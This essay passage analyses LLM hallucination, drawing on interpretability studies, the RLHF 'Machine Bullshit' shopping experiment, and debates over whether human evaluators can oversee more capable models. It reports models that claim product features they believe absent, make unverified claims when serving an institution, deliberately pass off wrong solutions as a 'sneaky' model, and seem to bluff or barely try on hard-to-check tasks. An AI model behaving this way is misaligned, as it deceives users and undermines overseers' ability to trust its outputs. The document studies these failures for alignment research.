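Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the mechanism behind such signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts, and found some directions that were active for films, cities, songs and athletes the model knew, and others for those it did not. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the chat version refuse questions about famous people, while strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about nonexistent people. The researchers found these directions in the pretrained model, so later training apparently attached refusal to a signal that was already there.

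*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Components that favour declining to answer were active by default when a user asked a question, and recognition of a familiar name suppressed them. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When the researchers activated the "known answer" components, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

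The mechanism can also misfire without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. It recognised his name, which suppressed the default refusal, but it did not have a reliable memory of his papers. Treating recognition of a name as knowledge of particular facts about the person may help to explain why so many of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's invented references paired a real author with a made-up title. The model has a signal of whether it knows the answer in these cases, but the signal is wrong, so the failure is one of capability.

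Hu and colleagues found another capability failure in their tests of similar scientists, where models chose the wrong person despite answering questions about the relevant facts correctly. They describe an answer $y$ to a prompt $z$ as a weighted mixture of reasoning paths:

$$P(y \mid z) = \sum_{k,t} P(k,t \mid z)\, P(y \mid z; k,t)$$

Here $k$ is the cue the model picks up, such as a scientist's name, and $t$ is the task it associates with that cue. The weights are assumed to come from how often the cue and task appeared in pretraining, and the rest of the prompt is assumed not to shift them. If the tempting path was nine times as common as the right one, it gets 90% of the weight.

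If the assumption were literally true, a model would choose wrongly more than half the time whenever the wrong scientist was more familiar. The highest error rate measured on names alone was 37.2%, so the models must often have used the fact that settled the question. The account works better as an explanation of the remaining errors. On the Codex definition, these errors count as misalignment only if better prompting or light fine-tuning would get the model to combine the facts, and the model's knowing each fact separately doesn't establish that.

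### Indifference to truth after RLHF

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Machine Bullshit* by giving the model the facts and looking at whether training changed what it did with them. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

They used 1,200 shopping scenarios in which an assistant has a table of product features and the customer can see only the prices. The customer asks for a feature, such as a certain type of screen. The researchers made three versions of each scenario, in which the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the table. They then compared the claims of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF, using another model to classify each claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

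| The product's feature | Assistant claimed it was present, before / after RLHF | Assistant expressed uncertainty, before / after | Assistant claimed it was absent, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% / 97.8% | 8.8% / 1.0% | 3.7% / 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% / 84.5% | 62.3% / 9.7% | 16.8% / 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% / 67.9% | 26.3% / 6.3% | 61.9% / 25.8% |

Before RLHF, the assistant usually admitted that it didn't know whether the product had an unspecified feature, but afterwards it usually claimed that it did. Claims that the product had features the table listed as absent rose almost as much. In Llama 2 7B, false claims also rose, from 22.3% to 79.1% for unspecified features and from 18.8% to 70.9% for absent ones. The information was in the prompt throughout, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the change.

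RLHF might instead have damaged the model's ability to read the table. To check, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about each feature and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its internal belief, $p$. They compared this with its explicit claim to the customer, $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

$$BI = 1 - |r(p,y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Imagine that a model gives a 90% probability to half the features and 10% to the rest. If it claims only the likely ones, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims 70% of the unlikely ones, the correlation falls to 0.42 and the index rises to 0.58. A model that always claimed the opposite of its belief would again score 0, because a consistent liar's claims still depend on what it believes.

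RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The trained model made many more claims about features it had given a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF made the model less committed to reporting the truth but changed its grasp of the truth much less.

The index separates two kinds of hallucination that an error count combines: honest mistakes, where the claim matches a wrong belief, and claims made regardless of belief. But it treats the probability of a multiple-choice answer as a belief, and critics such as the biologist Carl Bergstrom deny that language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. It can also mislead when beliefs hardly vary, because two quantities can't correlate strongly if one of them barely changes. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.987 and 0.952, close to the maximum, on another of the paper's tests, but that test used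 only cases with a known drawback, so these scores are weak evidence of indifference. The table of claims doesn't have this problem.

The study's main limitation is the kind of training it examined. The RLHF models came from the team's earlier work on hindsight feedback, which relied on simulation, and were trained for immediate customer satisfaction. More than 80% of the trained model's replies received the top rating. The results show what this kind of reward can do to two small models in a shop setting, but not how much paid raters change a commercial assistant's behavior.

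Conflicting instructions had a similar effect without any training. When prompts made the assistant serve an institution's interests as well as the user's, the share of replies with unverified claims rose by about 26 percentage points in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. Another model labelled the replies, and people given the same task agreed with one another only slightly, so the exact figures are uncertain. Such a large change from prompting alone suggests that the models could have made fewer unverified claims.

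### How many errors a model could catch

The shopping assistant is a clear case of misalignment, but it had access to the answer. Errors on questions answered from memory are harder to classify. The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many errors a model could catch by itself, because their safeguard of answering twice used no information from outside the model. The table gives the estimate for each model, which may be slightly off because of rounding.

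| Model | Wrong answers avoided per 100 questions | Share of errors caught | Right answers given up per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 68% | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 68% | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 32 | 68% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33% | 3 |

Three of the four models could have caught about two thirds of their errors. For all four, the trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right one does good. If we accept OpenAI's ranking and a penalty of that size for wrong answers, the errors the models could have caught are alignment failures, because a simple prompting method was enough to avoid them.

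A defender of the capability reading can point to the right answers that are lost. A model that could tell when it was making things up would lose none of them, and would not repeat the errors that pass the safeguard. The defender can also argue that information in a network is of little use if the model can't act on it. Moon's small models hardly responded to the stated threshold even when he told them the probability that their answers were right.

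Training experiments weaken that last argument. When Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a three-valued reward, its wrong answers from memory fell by more than half, with almost no loss of right ones. The test questions weren't in the training set, so the model can't have memorised which ones to decline. It must have learned to use information it already had about its own reliability.

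The mixed reading fits these results best. A model usually lacks a fact because its capability is limited, as the bound on pretraining errors implies. Its failure to say "I don't know" is an alignment failure to the extent that its signal of ignorance is reliable. In the gray zone, or when a familiar name triggers a false signal, both are limits of capability. The share of hallucination that counts as misalignment therefore varies with the model and the set of questions, and it grows as researchers find better ways to extract what a model can tell about itself.

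### What this implies for the causes

Much of the evidence on self-knowledge fits all four views, because each mainly explains why a model answers when it should abstain. The guessing-incentive view explains ordinary factual errors well. It requires that a model have some idea of how likely it is to be right, and that its reward give it no reason to use that knowledge. The SimpleQA safeguard and the change of reward both suggest that these conditions hold.

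The knowledge-gap view also assumes that models have a signal of ignorance. Kang and colleagues taught Llama 2 7B to abstain more as questions became less familiar, which required the model to distinguish unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. On this view, fine-tuning attaches the wrong response to that signal, and the directions that Ferrando and colleagues found make this plausible. Hidden knowledge is harder to explain this way, because when a model ranks the right answer first and still gives a wrong one, the question was within its knowledge.

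The shopping experiment fits the verification-failure view, since a customer who can see only prices can't check a claim about a screen. It fits the detail-preference view almost as well, because customers also like good news and definite answers. Showing raters the feature table would help separate the two views, and so would marking the errors in the composer's biographies.

For questions answered from memory, the strongest test of the view that models hallucinate because raters cannot check facts would compare claims that raters can easily look up with claims they can't, where the model is equally uncertain about both. A probe could identify claims with equal uncertainty, but none of the probe studies sorted claims by how easy they were to check.

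## Whether hallucination supports the evaluator-advantage explanation

Many researchers think RLHF has worked because people could tell a model's good answers from its bad ones. According to the evaluator-advantage explanation, people could do this because they were more able than the models, so RLHF will work less well once models surpass them. Confident falsehoods about facts that raters don't know look like an early example of that failure.

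### Who holds the explanation

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, calls RLHF very effective "when human evaluators can tell if model behavior is good or bad". It gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly.

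Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, makes the same contrast in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Overseeing systems that are less smart than humans "should not be that hard", he writes, because a person can read what the model did, see what is wrong and correct it. With a system smarter than humans, the problems may be too subtle for anyone to catch. The essay *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* likewise argues that current methods depend on human supervision, which will become unreliable as models become superhuman.

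Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said in a July 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people hired to look at answers from ChatGPT or Claude "can usually tell what's going on". In January 2026, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what models produce.

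Leike also relies on a slightly different claim. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that "evaluation is easier than generation for a lot of tasks". Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly write that RLHF, when it works well, takes advantage of the fact that recognising good behaviour is much easier than demonstrating it. This claim doesn't require the rater to be more able than the model, just as a person can recognise a good joke without being able to write one.

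### Who reads hallucination as an early sign

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, gives the clearest statement that raters' mistakes are already producing falsehoods. It lists persuasive but false content among the failures already seen in models, along with cheating on coding tasks and agreeing with users who are wrong. The labeller, who may be a non-expert or a weaker model, sometimes ranks a confident falsehood above an honest answer, so training rewards falsehoods that reviewers miss. Having a trusted expert check every response would cost too much.

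Casper and colleagues are more cautious. In their introduction, they list hallucination, political bias and leaks of private information among the problems that persisted in deployed models despite RLHF. They also describe how RLHF can encourage confidence even when raters make no mistakes. If the pretrained model's confident answers tend to be correct, a reward model can learn to reward confidence itself.

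Hubinger and Leike hold the evaluator-advantage explanation but don't think the advantage has ended. Asked whether we already face the problem of overseeing systems smarter than ourselves, Hubinger answers "no, not really!" He says that when people need a model's help to review a long record of what another model did, it is because the record is so long, not because any of it is too hard for them to understand. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* also reports that both men say the hardest test is still to come.

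Leike considers it a worrying sign that o3 "lies a lot", but he attributes such problems to the growth of reinforcement learning, not to models becoming more capable than their judges. He reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google became more aligned during 2025. His main evidence is a test in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. He calls this test very imperfect.

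On this view, hallucination in models up to early 2026 can't show what happens when evaluators lose their advantage. Anyone who disagrees has to argue that evaluators lose it at different times for different tasks, and lost it first for obscure facts.

### The inference in steps

The argument from hallucination to the explanation runs as follows:

1. RLHF works where raters can judge the model's answers.
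2. Raters cannot judge claims about obscure facts.
3. Models trained with RLHF hallucinate about obscure facts.
4. The failure appears where the explanation predicts it, so the explanation is confirmed.

#### Does RLHF work where raters can judge?

Raters' ability to check facts is not sufficient to prevent hallucination. InstructGPT made more closed-domain errors after RLHF than after fine-tuning alone, although its raters could read the source text.

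It may not be strictly necessary either. Burns and colleagues tested what a strong model learns from a supervisor weaker than itself, using models in the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels, and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the larger model, the student, recovers:

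$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly half the gap on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. Adding a term to the training loss that encouraged confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, as reward models do, the student did little better than its supervisor.

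Leike called the preference result some evidence that RLHF will not scale, but warned that people are not small models. Burns and colleagues add that their student models had an easier task than future models may have, because the pretraining text already contained examples of human-level performance.

The experiments also show why facts are a difficult case. Burns and colleagues hope that the supervisor only has to bring out knowledge a strong model already has. But no supervisor can bring out a fact the model never learned. Even training on perfect labels therefore leaves the model unable to answer new questions of that sort, though good supervision can still teach it to abstain.

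#### Are raters unable to judge obscure facts?

Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if addressing it would require something other than RLHF. They class rater mistakes due to limited time, attention or care as tractable, along with those due to missing information. For example, raters watching a robot hand on a flat screen couldn't tell that it had only moved in front of the object it was supposed to grasp.

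Most of the factual errors in the rater studies belong with these, since raters would have caught many of them with practice, more time or better sources.

The fundamental problem is that people judge difficult work badly even with all the information and plenty of time. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others in which people evaluating model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Raters may therefore struggle most clearly with errors they could check against a supplied text, which the argument treats as the easy case.

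#### Do the errors appear where judging fails?

Models make more errors about obscure facts, as the evaluator-advantage explanation predicts. But facts that few raters know are usually also rare in the pretraining text, so the knowledge-gap and guessing-incentive views would predict the same pattern even if raters had perfect knowledge.

Language models also make errors that are easy to check, such as inventing references. Errors appear even when human raters play little or no part in training, as in pretrained models and in reasoning models trained largely on machine-checked rewards. So although the pattern in the third step is real, it does little to distinguish the evaluator-advantage explanation from its rivals.

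### How far hallucination should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure this. The odds that an explanation is true, after an observation, are

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{explanation true})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{explanation false})}$$

The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration. The last column starts from even odds, a 50% chance that the explanation is true.

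| Observation | Probability if true | Probability if false | Odds multiplied by | New chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination persists after RLHF | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| Hallucination disappears after RLHF | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Errors fall when only the evaluator gains evidence | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% |
| Errors do not fall when only the evaluator gains evidence | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 25% |

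Hallucination raises the probability that the evaluator-advantage explanation is true from 50% to 53%. Hallucination is 90% likely if the explanation is true, but it is almost as likely under the rival causes. Doubling the odds would take six independent observations of this strength. The court rulings in Charlotin's database don't count as separate observations, since they mostly show the same thing, that chat models invent things.

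How strongly hallucination supports the evaluator-advantage explanation depends on the 0.8 probability that the rival causes would have produced it anyway. Someone who thinks those causes would probably not have been enough might put the probability at 0.5, and hallucination would then multiply the odds of the evaluator-advantage explanation by 1.8. A figure of 0.5 is hard to defend, because models make many false claims before raters are involved, and OpenAI and others have shown how ordinary scoring favours guessing.

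If hallucination had disappeared after RLHF, the odds of the evaluator-advantage explanation would have halved, so the absence of hallucination would have been stronger evidence than its presence is. The low error rates of the best models in 2026 are not quite the same evidence, because developers have changed much else about training since 2022.

A test that gives evidence only to the evaluator is more informative because the model's missing knowledge and the reward for guessing stay the same. The nearest result so far is the programming control by Wen and colleagues, in which a more accurate reward produced more correct programs. The table's factor of 2 may be too high for that result, because even someone who credits RLHF's success to something else would expect better rewards to help a little. If the probability in the third column is 0.6 instead of 0.4, the odds rise by only a third.

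If errors fell sharply in this test when the evaluator gained evidence, that would show that training depends on good judgment, but not that raters' judgment was good in the past because they were more able than the models.

### Ability and checkability

The early chat models were much less able than their raters in most respects, but they had read far more. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, note that a model like GPT-3 has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a good deal that is inaccurate, outdated or debunked. Raters therefore never had an advantage in breadth of factual knowledge, so hallucination can't show what happens when they lose it.

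Leike's talk avoids some of this difficulty by describing the problem as supervising AI on hard tasks instead of supervising AI that is smarter than us. One of his examples is deciding whether a statement is true. He said such tasks weren't too hard at the time because developers could pay people for the answers. The rater studies suggest this was optimistic for facts, even when raters could search the web.

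Judging an answer is easier than producing one only when the answer, or something the judge can consult, contains evidence of whether it is right. A rater can follow the steps of a proof or run a program, but a date of birth contains no such evidence. Without a source, a rater who doesn't know the date is in no better position than the model that guessed it, even if the rater is much more intelligent. With a register of births, anyone who can read could check the date.

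People can also fail to judge work well within their ability. Leike described an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to decide whether a model's solution to a grade-school mathematics problem was right. When the researchers trained the model only to reach correct answers, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. In a second version, the researchers trained the model to convince a small "verifier" model that its correct solutions were correct. They also trained a "sneaky" model to pass off wrong solutions, so that the verifier had to learn the difference. People then judged the solutions faster and more accurately, although the model solved fewer problems than it could have with ordinary training. The same people judged the same kind of problem in both versions, so the difference was in how easy the solutions were to check.

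Hallucination is evidence about checkability in this sense, but it differs from the tasks that most worry people who hold the evaluator-advantage explanation. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", such as steering a body of research, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A claim about a person's birthday has a clear criterion, and the difficulty is the effort of applying it. Hubinger says that overseeing smarter systems is hard because there is no way to obtain the ground truth, but for most hallucinations someone can obtain it.

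### Replies from both sides

A defender of the inference can reply that the reason a rater misses a false claim doesn't change what the model learns. Casper and colleagues similarly say that limits on time, attention or care can amount to partial observability even when the rater has all the information. If developers never pay raters to check a claim, training rewards the false claim just as it would if checking were impossible. Models also write longer answers with more sources as they improve, so the cost of full checking rises. On this reply, the advantage ends when checking becomes too expensive, which may be long before models are smarter than people.

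This is a reasonable account of how oversight could fail, but it changes the explanation by making RLHF's success depend on how much checking developers were willing to pay for. More money or a better search tool could then restore the evaluators' advantage without making any rater more capable.

The defender can also point out that the pattern extends beyond facts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing, and often seem to be bluffing. In one respect this is better evidence than hallucination about obscure facts, because a shortage of pretraining data doesn't obviously explain it. But the evidence is the writer's own experience of using the models, and the writer expects this behaviour to have partly different causes from the models' habit of making poor work look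 successful.

Critics can question whether human judgment explains RLHF's success. One commenter on Hubinger's essay argues that developers now need little human data to align a model, because they can give it written principles and rely on the concept of goodness it learned in pretraining. If that is right, raters' comparisons mainly selected behaviour that the model could already produce, and RLHF might have worked with fairly poor judges. This would fit what Burns and colleagues found on language tasks, though not their weak results on preferences. Hallucination also gives it some support, since a model can learn from text what an honest answer looks like without learning the fact it needs.

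The same commenter cites Bowman and colleagues' experiment as evidence that people can supervise models that know more than they do. Participants answered difficult exam questions, and questions about a story of about 5,000 words that they had five minutes to read. They could consult an unreliable chat model, whose answers they had to question. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

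The commenter says this "worked wonderfully", but Bowman and colleagues say their simple approach "does not succeed fully". They report results for only four people per task on 100 questions. They left out one participant from each task who had beaten the model without help, because the experiment was meant to study people who lacked the necessary knowledge or skills. Leike tried to help people find bugs with a model trained to point them out, but the result was inconclusive because the average improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

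If hallucination depends mostly on how much effort checking takes, tasks that nobody knows how to check are a better place to look for where the evaluator's advantage ends. Leike wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic had made little progress on supervising hard fuzzy tasks, even though its research on overseeing more capable models had focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the team's methods gave little help on the fuzzy tasks it had reliable labels for because those tasks don't benefit from reasoning.
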